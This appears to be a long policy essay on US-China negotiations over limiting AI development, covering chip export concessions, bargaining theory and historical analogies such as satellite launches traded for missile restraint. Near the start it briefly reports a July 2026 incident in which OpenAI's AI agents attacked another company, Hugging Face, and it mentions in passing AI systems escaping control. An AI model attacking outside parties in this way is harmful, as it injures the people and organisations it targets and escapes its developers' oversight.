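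Safety research is an unusual concession because the giver may want to share it anyway. Before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that the United States and China both publish their latest work on alignment and control, the methods for making AI systems do what their developers intend and for containing them when they don't. It argued that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because the American research would make Chinese models less likely to escape control. If that's right, Beijing can expect to receive the research without giving anything in return, so publishing it may be sensible but won't secure a cap on training.

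The think tank also suggested opening the talks with a technical briefing on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. The briefing might convince Chinese officials that an uncontrolled system is a danger to them. That would raise what they expect to gain from a deal, rather than compensate them for restraint.

Verification technology, such as chip-monitoring equipment, is useful mainly as part of an agreement. Washington could pay for it, or develop it jointly with Beijing, and install it one site at a time. The risk is that engineers who learn how a monitor works also learn its weaknesses, and Washington can't take that knowledge back.

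### What Washington got for the H20 and H200

Chinese officials have pressed for looser chip controls since the Geneva talks of 2024. Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* noted that in 2025 Beijing reportedly sought relief from controls on the advanced memory that AI processors need. Mark Beall, formerly the Pentagon's director of AI strategy and policy, met Chinese advisers and laboratory directors before the May 2026 summit. He writes in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that export controls topped their list of complaints.

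China seems to be pressing less hard on US export controls than it did before. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that nobody raised them in the September 2026 AI session. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) links this to China's growing confidence in its own chips.

Washington has meanwhile sold some of this access for money. Nvidia designed the H20, a relatively weak AI processor, to comply with earlier American limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked its sale to China anyway, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August the administration agreed to license the H20 and a similar chip, the MI308, from Nvidia's competitor AMD, in exchange for 15 percent of the companies' Chinese sales. Transformer objected that the American constitution bans taxes on exports.

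Commerce Secretary Lutnick had connected the H20 reversal to Chinese supplies of rare-earth magnets, so Washington may have received something besides cash, but it did not get a limit on Chinese AI. Beijing did not seem grateful either, since by September its internet regulator had again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed the decision, put the H200 at nearly six times the power of the H20. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

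- Shipments to China and Macau couldn't exceed half of what the company shipped to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China couldn't reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers and follow other compliance procedures.
- A third party had to test the chips in the United States.
- Chips that entered the United States on their way to China were subject to a 25 percent tariff.

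These conditions protected American supply and raised revenue. None of them asked China to limit what its companies trained.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but the companies had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

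Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of Chinese sales of the H200 and related products for the quarter ending on 25 October. A 25 percent charge on those sales could have raised at most about $600 million for the US government. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Financial Express, and some 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Most of the waiting chips probably hadn't yet been counted in Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, far below any plausible price.

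On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but didn't explain why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* adds that the administration never approved Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips for China, and that the H200 is two generations behind the company's leading products.

The episode casts doubt on whether chip access passes even the first test. Chinese companies valued the chips more than their government did. ByteDance and Tencent wanted them, but Beijing, which would have to sign any restraint deal, also wanted to protect China's own chipmakers. Beijing's reluctance may have been partly tactical. One ChinaFile contributor thought that the pressure on Nvidia in 2025 was meant to gain influence over the company's chief executive, whom Trump listened to. Either way, the United States relaxed its controls without learning what Beijing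 would have given in return.

The licensing process may also have approved a front company, New Matrix. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a New York Times investigation in which reporters found the company's listed building empty and two analysts suspected it was a front. If a government can't establish who is buying the chips, it will struggle to find them after a breach.

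Beijing may now care more about preventing new restrictions than about removing old ones. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls." Washington could offer to add no new controls as long as inspections went well. This wouldn't let China buy any chips it can't already buy, and Washington could renew the promise every few months or end it with a new regulation.

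Promising not to add new controls would require little of Washington, but Chinese officials may think they have already made concessions in return for that promise. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told The Korea Times that they regard any new control as a violation of the October 2025 trade truce. Washington's November 2026 rule on overseas data centers probably also makes such a promise harder to believe.

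### Chips in inspected data centers

A restraint deal could require China to house any chips it received in data centers open to American inspectors, who could check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. Washington could release each shipment after a successful inspection. The second and third tests would then look much easier to meet.

The fourth depends on where the buildings are. If they are in China, Beijing can expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, argues that a deal can make its own collapse more dangerous in this way. While AI development is slow, countries keep accumulating computing power and learning about software methods the deal forbids. A country that broke the deal could apply those methods to all its chips almost at once and gain a large advantage.

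Plan A would make the chips hard to keep. In a passage that hardlyworking1 quotes, China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces can advance on China's centers, and China is expected to destroy its chips before they arrive. China poses the same threat to America's chips in Mongolia. In Davidson's account, American chips also stop working unless they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China.

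In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, AI policy writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an objection from Kyle Corbitt, who couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in their country, particularly if the reason was that the United States could easily seize them. Mowshowitz didn't think this was an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked. Even if the host countries agreed, China would have to put some of its most valuable equipment within reach of the American military, and would presumably want a lot in return.

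Renting out computing time would be simpler than selling chips. American companies could rent it by the month in inspected data centers outside China, watch for large training runs, and cut off the service after a breach. Chinese companies would get much of the practical benefit of owning the chips, and Beijing's import rules already push them to keep H200s abroad. But Beijing would dislike depending on a service that American companies could cut off, and a company that had trained a model before the cutoff would still have the model.

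The November 2026 rule discourages this kind of remote access. That's reasonable while there is no deal, because the access gives China more computing power with nothing in return. A government negotiating restraint might want to allow it again, since access would be easier to cut off than a sale would be to reverse.

Chipmaking machines would be much more dangerous to offer. A machine can help produce chips for many years, so inspectors would have to monitor the factory and track its output. The supplier could withhold spare parts and servicing after a breach, but the machine might run for months without them.

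Judged by the four tests, the candidates compare as follows.

| Concession | Worth more to China than it costs the US? | Avoids feeding restrained AI? | Can the US stage it? | Can the US withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sent to China | Doubtful, since Beijing limits imports | No | Yes | Future shipments only |
| Chipmaking machines | Doubtful, given the danger to the US | No | Yes | Parts and servicing only |
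| Rented computing time in inspected centers abroad | Probably | While inspections work | Yes | Yes |
| No new chip controls | Yes, if Beijing believes it | Yes | By renewal | Yes |
| Tariff cuts and market access | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, at some cost to US buyers |
| Chinese factories in the US | Probably | Yes, outside AI | By project | Yes, which deters investors |
| Access to AI models | Depends on the US lead | Partly | Yes | Yes |
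| Published algorithms | Doubtful, because the US loses its lead | No | Yes | No |
| Safety research | Yes, but China may get it free | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Verification equipment | Yes, inside a deal | Yes | By site | Equipment, but not knowledge |
| Fewer arms for Taiwan | Beijing values it highly, but Taiwan bears much of the cost | Uncertain | By sale | Slowly |

### Satellite launches for missile restraint

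The United States has traded access to a sensitive technology for Chinese restraint before. In the 1990s it used permission to launch American-made satellites on Chinese rockets to discourage China from exporting missiles.

The United States and six allies had set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Its members agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the technology to make them. China wasn't a member. It had sold long-range missiles to Saudi Arabia and was preparing to supply Pakistan with the shorter-range M-11.

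China also wanted to earn money by launching other countries' satellites on its Long March rockets. American companies made most commercial satellites, so a launch in China usually needed an American export licence. The Reagan administration agreed to the first such launches in 1988. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress required the president to approve an exception for each launch.

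In June 1991 the George H. W. Bush administration imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for helping Pakistan's missile programme. One of them, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, also sold the satellite launches. When Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing that November, China promised to observe the regime's guidelines. It confirmed the promise in writing in February 1992, and Washington lifted the sanctions the following month.

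The promise didn't hold for long. In September 1992 Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which infuriated Beijing, and reports of M-11 shipments to Pakistan followed within months. In August 1993 the Clinton administration concluded that China had supplied M-11 equipment and imposed new sanctions, which blocked satellite exports. The satellite maker Hughes lobbied hard to have the sanctions lifted.

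China and the United States made a second bargain in October 1994. Washington would lift the sanctions, and China would not export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. China advertised the M-11 with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 800 kilograms, but the new wording covered it because it could fly further with a lighter warhead.

China doesn't seem to have exported complete missiles of this class during the rest of the decade. But American intelligence agencies continued to report Chinese help for missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, including equipment and expertise for a Pakistani missile factory. China had largely stopped the most visible sales, while its companies kept supplying parts and knowledge.

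In March 1998 a White House memo, which soon leaked, proposed that the United States make satellite approvals much easier and allow more launches if China joined the Missile Technology Control Regime and controlled its missile exports. China agreed only to study membership.

The two governments reached a third bargain in November 2000. China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and said it would publish a list of controlled exports. The United States waived sanctions for past Chinese transfers and agreed to resume processing satellite licences. In September 2001 Washington sanctioned another Chinese company for helping Pakistan, and licence processing stopped again. China published its export-control list in August 2002.

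The launches had meanwhile caused a scandal in the United States. Long March rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in January 1995 and February 1996. Engineers from Hughes and another manufacturer, Space Systems/Loral, helped investigate the failures and gave Chinese engineers technical analysis without the required licences.

A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that this help had improved the reliability of Chinese rockets and could benefit Chinese ballistic missiles. The Senate Intelligence Committee also concluded that the information could help China improve its missiles. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox report for factual errors and for overstating the damage. It is easier to show that engineers passed on useful information than to show that it made a particular missile better. Loral later agreed to pay $20 million to settle the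 government's case. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million.

The licences did well on the third and fourth tests. Washington could grant them one launch at a time, and more than once it stopped granting them. China made a stronger promise each time it wanted them back, which is reasonable evidence that the concession mattered, though not conclusive, because China also wanted better relations with Washington for other reasons and was gradually accepting international limits on weapons exports. The licences met the fourth test only for future launches, because Washington could not take back what Chinese engineers had already learned.

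Exchanging chips for AI restraint would be riskier, because the chips could directly help China break its promise. The leaked knowledge was harmful, but it helped China's own rockets, and China had only promised to limit its missile exports. The M-11 dispute also shows how much a deal's wording matters. If an AI deal limited training runs above a certain size, companies might stay just below that size and improve the model by other means, much as China advertised a missile just below the range limit.

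### Whether to trade chip access

Washington could offer Beijing access to chips, since computing power is what China's AI companies most obviously lack. Other concessions might be too small to justify Beijing giving up the chance to lead in AI. Chip access also loses value as China's own chips improve, so Washington has a reason to trade it while Beijing still wants it.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* supports looser controls on other grounds. It argues that strict controls may not work, that they shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market, and that the danger of loosening them depends on superintelligence being near. Its claim that AI progress had plateaued has held up poorly. In 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that development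 could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. A government that thought superintelligence was distant would also have less reason to make concessions for restraint, so the Brookings argument is better suited to selling chips for profit than to trading them for a cap.

Opponents of chip sales to China would never offer chips in exchange for AI restraint. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Feith argues that computing power is China's main chokepoint in AI (something it needs and can't readily replace), and that the American advantage will last only if policy preserves it. Their best argument is that if Beijing left a deal after three years, it would keep the chips delivered during that time.

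Beall would tighten export controls while still cooperating with China on a few dangers, such as AI weapons and systems that escape control. He expects shared fear to be enough to bring China along. That may be true for an emergency channel, which requires China to give up little, but fear might not be enough for a cap on AI development, which would require it to give up far more. If Washington also refused to relax any control whatever China did, Beijing couldn't get controls eased by changing its behaviour.

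There is room between these positions because chip controls differ. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* distinguishes "foundational" controls from "transactional" ones and finds that the Trump administration is pursuing both without coordinating them. Greer made a similar distinction in September 2026 when he said that Washington had excluded national security controls from trade talks. Rented computing time and a promise of no new controls are easier to treat as transactional than a shipment of chips or machines, because Washington can end them without having to recover anything from China.

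Those who prefer to share AI's benefits want to give China a stake in the deal without giving it the means to break away. If Chinese hospitals and companies depended on AI services that would stop after a breach, Beijing would lose those services for as long as it stayed outside the agreement. Friedman's objection applies most strongly to sharing algorithms, which would remove the American lead. It applies less to finished services and a share of revenue, but these may be too small to persuade a government that expects its own companies to provide them soon.

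## Where bargaining leverage comes from

In the market-opening example, A opens 95 percent of its market in exchange for B's restraint, although B would have settled for 40 percent. Leverage is the ability to shift such terms in one's own favour. A state has leverage if it can tolerate the no-deal outcome, make that outcome worse for its rival, or wait longer than its rival can.

The example counted the no-deal outcome as zero for both sides. If A would instead get a without a deal, and B would get b, the Nash solution makes the product

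(6 − 4x − a)(5x − 2 − b)

as large as possible. The price is then

x = (38 − 5a + 4b) ÷ 40,

up to a limit of 1, when A's market is completely open. Setting a and b to zero gives 0.95 again.

### Being able to walk away

Suppose A improves its defences against AI-driven cyberattacks, which it would need mainly if B refused restraint. If that raises a from 0 to 1, the price falls to 0.825 and A gains 2.7 from the deal instead of 2.2, though B has done nothing differently. The defences also protect A if the talks fail.

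Fear has the opposite effect. If A's leaders expect a disaster without a deal, a is negative and B can demand more. At a = −1 the formula gives a value above 1, so A would open its whole market. This is a problem for people campaigning for a restraint deal, because the warnings that persuade voters also show the rival how badly the government needs an agreement. A's position improves if B comes to share the fear, since a fall of 1 in B's no-deal outcome offsets a fall of 0.8 in A's. A joint briefing on an AI accident, like the one the Center for American Progress proposed, could therefore get A better terms as well as make a deal more likely.

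The Trump administration isn't asking for AI restraint, so by its own reckoning it loses nothing if China refuses a deal. It would therefore have more leverage in negotiating one than a president who badly wanted it.

### What a threat does to the price

Now suppose A warns that if B refuses, A will cut off a product that B needs. The cut-off would leave B worse off by 2 and A no worse off, so b falls to −2 and the price falls to 0.75. B gets a worse deal even though A never cuts anything off. If the cut-off would also cost A 1 in lost sales, the price falls only to 0.875.

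| Cost to B if A carries out the threat | Cost to A | Price (x) | A's gain from the deal | B's gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | No threat | 0.95 | 2.2 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.875 | 2.5 | 2.375 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.975 | 2.1 | 2.875 |

The formula multiplies B's loss by 4 and A's by 5. The threat therefore lowers the price only if

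B's loss > 1.25 × A's loss.

The 1.25 is what B gains for each unit that A gives up by opening its market, and a different concession would give a different figure.

A threat can also produce an agreement that no concession could. When B lost 6 from restraint, even a complete market opening was too little to compensate it. If the threat means B would lose 2 by refusing, B accepts any x of at least 0.8, and the Nash solution is a complete opening. B ends up at −1, which is worse than its position before the threat but better than the −2 it would get by refusing. It will look for a way out of the deal as soon as the threat weakens.

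But B can make threats too. If B could impose a loss of 1.6 on A without losing anything itself, it would cancel out A's threat of 2 and return the price to its original 0.95, though a breakdown in the talks would now hurt them both.

None of this works unless the other side believes the threat. Once talks have failed, cutting off the product would lower A's payoff by 1 and bring it no benefit, so A would rather not do it. If B knows this, it will ignore the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling examined this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* explains that a threat or promise commits someone to do something that may not be in their narrow interest when the time comes.

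*Credible Commitments*, a game theory text from the University of California, San Diego, describes several ways to make such a commitment believable. A government can limit its options, for instance by passing a law that imposes sanctions automatically. It can change its future payoffs, perhaps by publicly staking its reputation so that backing down would damage it. It can also raise the risk of a confrontation that neither side fully controls.

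The same text proves that a threat can be credible without hurting the opponent more than the state making it, contrary to a common claim. This is consistent with the 1.25 rule. Credibility only requires that the state would rather carry out the threat than back down, while the rule shows whether a credible threat improves the terms once both sides start haggling. A state that could commit to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer might succeed with a threat that hurt it badly, because B would weigh only its own losses. But few governments can make such a commitment, since they can't stop a rival from making a counteroffer.

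### Promises, threats and what the rival expects

A government has to deliver on a promise if it works and carry out a threat if it fails, so the choice between them depends on the odds of success. In the example, A loses 1.6 by opening four-tenths of the market if B accepts, and nothing if B refuses. With a threat that A would lose 1 by carrying out, A loses nothing if B gives in. If each has the same chance s of working, A's expected loss is 1.6s from the promise and 1 − s from the threat, so the threat is better for A when s is above about 38 percent. A government that overestimates its chances will therefore threaten too often. It may also make its threats too large, since it doesn't expect to carry them out.

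It isn't always obvious whether a government is promising a reward or threatening a punishment. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin compares an action with what the target expected when the other side began trying to influence it. The action is a reward if it leaves the target better off than it expected, and a punishment if it leaves the target worse off. For example, a $100 bonus isn't a reward for a worker who expected $200.

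Expectations also change, so a government can punish first and then offer to stop. In an example Baldwin takes from Schelling, someone tips a boat and promises to stop if the other passenger rows. Schelling called this a threat, but Baldwin prefers to treat it as a punishment, which lowers the passenger's expectations, followed by a promise.

The tariff cuts that Washington and Beijing discussed in November 2026 could turn from a reward into a threat once Chinese officials count on them, because making the cuts depend on AI restraint would then take away something those officials thought they had. If Washington had instead offered the cuts from the start in return for a limit on AI, Beijing could have refused and been no worse off than it expected to be. A promise of no new chip controls, by contrast, is worth little to Beijing if it already expects none, and more if Washington has just imposed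 some. That gives Washington a reason to create the fear it then offers to relieve, though its promises become less believable each time it does so.

### Patience

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how much the ability to wait is worth. In his model, two players take turns proposing how to divide something until one accepts the other's offer. With each round of delay, what they are dividing keeps only a fraction, d1, of its value to player 1 and a fraction, d2, of its value to player 2. These fractions are the players' discount factors.

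Let v be the share player 1 gets when it makes the offer, and w the share player 2 gets when it does. Player 2 can always refuse and make its own offer in the next round, which is worth d2 × w to it now. Player 1 has to match that but needn't offer more, so

1 − v = d2 × w.

By the same reasoning, 1 − w = d1 × v. Combining the two gives the first proposer's share:

v = (1 − d2) ÷ (1 − d1 × d2).

If d1 is 0.9 and d2 is 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.71, when it speaks first. It would still get about 0.64 if player 2 spoke first, so most of its advantage comes from patience. If the two values were swapped, making player 1 the less patient, it would get only about 0.36 even when speaking first.

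In the market-opening example, A could gain at most 4.4 if it left B with nothing. If A proposes first and gets 0.71 of that, it gains about 3.1, which implies a price of about 0.71 (the two 0.71s match by coincidence). Patience is worth slightly more to A here than a free threat that would lower B's payoff by 2.

Rubinstein also considered players who bear a fixed cost for each round of delay. If player 1's cost is even slightly lower than player 2's, player 1 gets everything. If it is higher, player 1 gets only an amount equal to player 2's cost. People don't bargain quite like this. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that fairness and learning affected the outcome as well as rational calculation. Players tended to refuse offers they considered unfair, even when refusing left them worse off. Governments that have to defend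 a deal at home are probably also inclined to refuse such offers.

The model also assumes that nothing happens between offers except waiting, but Washington and Beijing keep changing tariffs and export controls between meetings. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* lets the players act in each period that passes without agreement. If they are patient enough, many outcomes become possible even when both are rational and fully informed, including long delays that benefit neither.

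Patience is harder in talks about AI because the systems keep improving. A cap on training that would prevent a dangerous model this year may come too late next year, so the side that wants restraint more urgently is less patient. A government that expects its position to improve can wait more easily, and both governments may expect that. American officials can hope that their lead will grow, and Chinese officials can hope that their chips will catch up. At least one side will be wrong, but neither has much reason to hurry while it still expects to gain by waiting.

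### When economic pressure works

A trade threat only sometimes gives leverage. William Norris, who studies economic statecraft at Texas A&M University, stresses that companies carry out most international trade, so governments have to work through companies' incentives. His *Typology of Security Externalities Memo* (2021) distinguishes "transactional" pressure, which tries to change what a state does, from "transformational" efforts to change what it wants.

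His 2025 article *Security Externalities* sets out three conditions for transactional pressure to work. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, summarises them:

- The target must need the trade more than the state that cuts it off.
- The target must have no ready substitute at a similar price.
- The demand must be in proportion to the pressure. No amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential.

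The first two conditions determine whether B's loss is large enough, relative to A's, to satisfy the 1.25 rule. The third concerns how much B gives up by accepting restraint. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, sanctions cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war annual output, yet it stayed in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove it out.

Andrade thinks that the last decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of the conditions. Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more in China than in the United States, so cutting off trade hurt American companies too. Tariffs also led companies to buy from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead, so total American imports kept rising even as China's share of direct imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024. And the United States demanded too much, because Beijing had made self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing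 a national goal.

That seems too sweeping for the most powerful AI chips. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he calls Chinese companies extremely dependent on American computing power. Those companies can use considerably more computing power than China produces, because they also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. But the estimate suggests that China needs this trade more than America does and would struggle to replace it quickly.

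The third condition is the hardest to meet. China would give up little under a ban on AI systems that launch nuclear weapons, but it could give up a great deal under a cap on its most advanced models. A chip shortage that persuades China to accept the ban could therefore be far too small to persuade it to accept the cap.

China also meets the first two conditions in rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. It controls about 70 percent of the world's supply, according to China Focus.

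### The confrontation of 2025

In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Shortages soon forced some car factories to stop work. Tariffs on both sides had passed 100 percent before negotiators agreed in May to reduce them. Washington then restricted sales of chip-design software to China, but lifted the restriction in July as part of an arrangement that also covered rare earths.

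The truce nearly collapsed in the autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls, which would have covered foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. When he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, China agreed to suspend the October controls and the United States the ownership rule, each for a year.

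Beijing's chokepoint was evidently strong enough to make Washington shelve a new export control. Beijing also gave up its own new measure, so the result resembles the case in which A's and B's threats cancel out. Each government mainly wanted the other to withdraw a measure announced within the previous few weeks. Because these demands were modest, the episode is weak evidence about whether either government could use such pressure to get a cap on AI.

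The suspended measures can return. Technology analyst Paul Triolo told The Korea Times that Beijing would respond to new American controls with wider restrictions on rare earths and the equipment used to produce them.

### Using a chokepoint speeds its replacement

A company that fears losing a supplier will pay for a substitute, even a worse one. Its orders bring the new supplier money and experience, so the substitute improves and the company needs the original supplier less. Some companies will switch as a precaution while they still have access to the original supplier.

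China is becoming less dependent on foreign AI chips. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, The Korea Times reports, with Huawei and Cambricon leading the domestic suppliers that take the rest. Kyle Chan, a Chinese technology specialist at Brookings, said that the American controls of 2022 may have surprised Beijing, but that China has since made real progress on its own supply chain. Beijing's delay in admitting Nvidia's H200 left the company with unsold chips, for which it took a $400 million charge in the first half of 2026.

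The market shares overstate how far China has caught up. Foreign companies lost sales partly because the two governments blocked those sales, and a Chinese company that can't buy an American chip may settle for a weaker one. TrendForce's figures are also compatible with McGuire's 2 percent, because Chinese suppliers can dominate their home market while the country produces far less computing power than it wants. Washington has probably lost much of its ability to deny China usable AI chips, but it can still limit how much computing power China has.

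If substitutes reduce B's loss from the threat from 2 to 1 while A's loss stays at 1, the price rises from 0.875 to 0.975, and A would do better to make no threat.

The same process applies to rare earths. In July 2025, three months after China's first restrictions, the US Defense Department agreed to invest in MP Materials, which runs the only active American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The restrictions have given China's customers a reason to build new mines and processing plants, but these take years to build, so China's leverage will last for a while.

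Leaving a chokepoint unused doesn't preserve it indefinitely. Beijing wanted self-sufficiency before the 2022 export controls, so some of the American market share would have disappeared anyway. Each time Washington uses its chip leverage for something else, it has less left to trade for AI restraint.

### Widening the lead before bargaining

McGuire thinks Washington should increase its leverage before it seeks an agreement. He puts China about eight months behind in AI and thinks Beijing won't accept serious limits while it expects to close the gap. He also thinks Beijing has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments. Chinese military strategists have written that the Soviet Union's arms control concessions contributed to its decline.

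McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen export controls and hope that China behaves well after catching up. It could wait for a frightening event like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Or Washington could close every loophole in its chip controls and expand the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. McGuire recommends the third, along with talks confined to AI safety. He expects Beijing would then see American AI as a grave danger and welcome even modest limits on it. China would also be more likely to comply, because better American models could help detect and punish cheating.

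He has a strong argument about China's incentives. Under the earlier formula, China signs without side concessions if p × G is greater than C. A larger American lead increases G, because American restraint would protect China from more, and reduces C, because China would be giving up a smaller chance of winning. It also makes China's no-deal outcome worse, so the United States would have to offer less to get China to agree.

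But the lead also affects p. A United States two years ahead would have less to fear from Chinese retaliation, so China would have less reason to trust it to keep its side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that G rises from 5 to 10 as the lead grows, but p falls from 0.8 to 0.3. China's expected gain then falls from 4 to 3. If C were 3.5 in both cases, China would sign at the start and refuse later. McGuire could reply that C would fall too. If it fell to 2, China would sign even with the lower p. Unless inspections of American data centers keep p high, the plan works only if China's hopes of winning fade faster than its trust in American promises. McGuire writes about how to make China comply but says little about what would hold the United States to a limit.

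The lead also changes what Washington wants. A president who believed the United States was about to win safely would have little reason to stop. If A's gain from restraint fell from 6 to −1, B might be ready to sign without any concession, but A would refuse. The agreement McGuire wants therefore depends on American leaders building a commanding lead and then agreeing to limit it. They might agree if they feared losing control of their own systems, but then they would also worry about the delay while they built the lead.

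The delay would be long. Even if Chinese progress stopped, the gap would grow by only one month per month, so widening it from eight months to eighteen would take ten months, and widening it to twenty-four would take sixteen. If China continued at half the American pace, those increases would take twenty and thirty-two months. McGuire himself says that AI models are doubling in capability every four months, which implies a sixteenfold increase in the sixteen months needed, at minimum, to reach a two-year lead. Someone who wants restraint because AI is moving too fast would have to accept that increase first.

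Pressure may also make China more determined to refuse. According to Andrade, Biden's export controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that they must not rely on another power in any critical sector. Chan's account of China's growing confidence suggests these officials now feel more able to act on that belief. McGuire's article doesn't discuss rare earths, though Washington had to back down over them only about six months before he wrote it.

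Events so far don't clearly support either side. McGuire predicted that Beijing would use AI talks to seek technology, as it had in 2024, but nobody raised export controls at the September 2026 session, perhaps because Beijing had grown more confident in Chinese chips. The November rule on overseas data centers closed one of the loopholes McGuire complained about, but it is only a few weeks old, which is too soon to see any effect on the gap.

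### Evidence from nuclear programmes

The closest thing to a statistical test comes from attempts to stop states acquiring nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions have succeeded mainly by keeping states from starting weapons programmes, which is hard to observe and so makes their record look poor.

Suppose twenty states are considering a weapons programme, and sixteen of them depend heavily on American trade and protection. If those sixteen expect sanctions, they may never start. The other four start anyway, Washington imposes sanctions, and one gives up. Counting only the sanctions imposed would give a success rate of 25 percent, although American pressure influenced seventeen of the twenty states.

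Nicholas Miller statistically compared countries from 1950 to 2000, analysed a dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programmes. He concluded that since the late 1970s sanctions had failed to halt programmes already under way but had deterred other states from starting. The change came after Congress passed legislation that made sanctions a credible consequence of seeking the bomb. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. The more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain.

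Other causes could have contributed to that decline, including the spread of the nonproliferation treaty after 1970. The link with dependence is more persuasive, because a general change in attitudes wouldn't by itself explain why the most dependent countries were the most likely to hold back. In an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, Julia MacDonald found his evidence on the role of American sanctions convincing.

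Applied to AI, Miller's account supports using sanctions to deter countries that depend on American chips and haven't yet begun to build frontier systems. It also suggests that sanctions are unlikely to work on China, because they usually fail against states that already have a programme under way and don't rely on the United States for their security. China's AI programme is already large.

In *Delaying Doomsday*, Mehta studies countries that began a nuclear programme and later gave it up, which is closer to what an AI deal would ask of China. She finds reversal most likely when other states both threaten sanctions and offer rewards, especially if military force remains possible. A review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly summarises her advice as making nuclear weapons harder to acquire and easier to surrender. Miller (2019), for the Center for a New American Security, likewise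 recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief when a state agrees to a bargain, and says this may require lifting sanctions imposed over other disputes.

On this evidence, McGuire's plan lacks an offer to China. Tighter controls would probably do more for an AI deal if Beijing knew which limit it would have to accept to get them relaxed, and by how much. But the countries that gave up nuclear programmes were mostly much weaker than those pressing them, and they gave up something the United States kept. China may find limits easier to accept because the United States would be bound by them too, but it can also resist far more pressure. Washington also couldn't credibly threaten to bomb data centers in China, which has nuclear weapons. Plan A tries to get around this by placing each country's chips within the other's reach, but China would have to sign the deal before that threat existed.

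## When a coalition bargains better than a single state

If Washington stops selling something to China, another country may sell it instead, which reduces China's loss. This is known in trade policy as backfilling. Allies can prevent it by refusing to sell as well. But a state doesn't always need allies to make a threat work, and a group that bargains as one sometimes does worse than its members would separately.

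### Substitutes and complements

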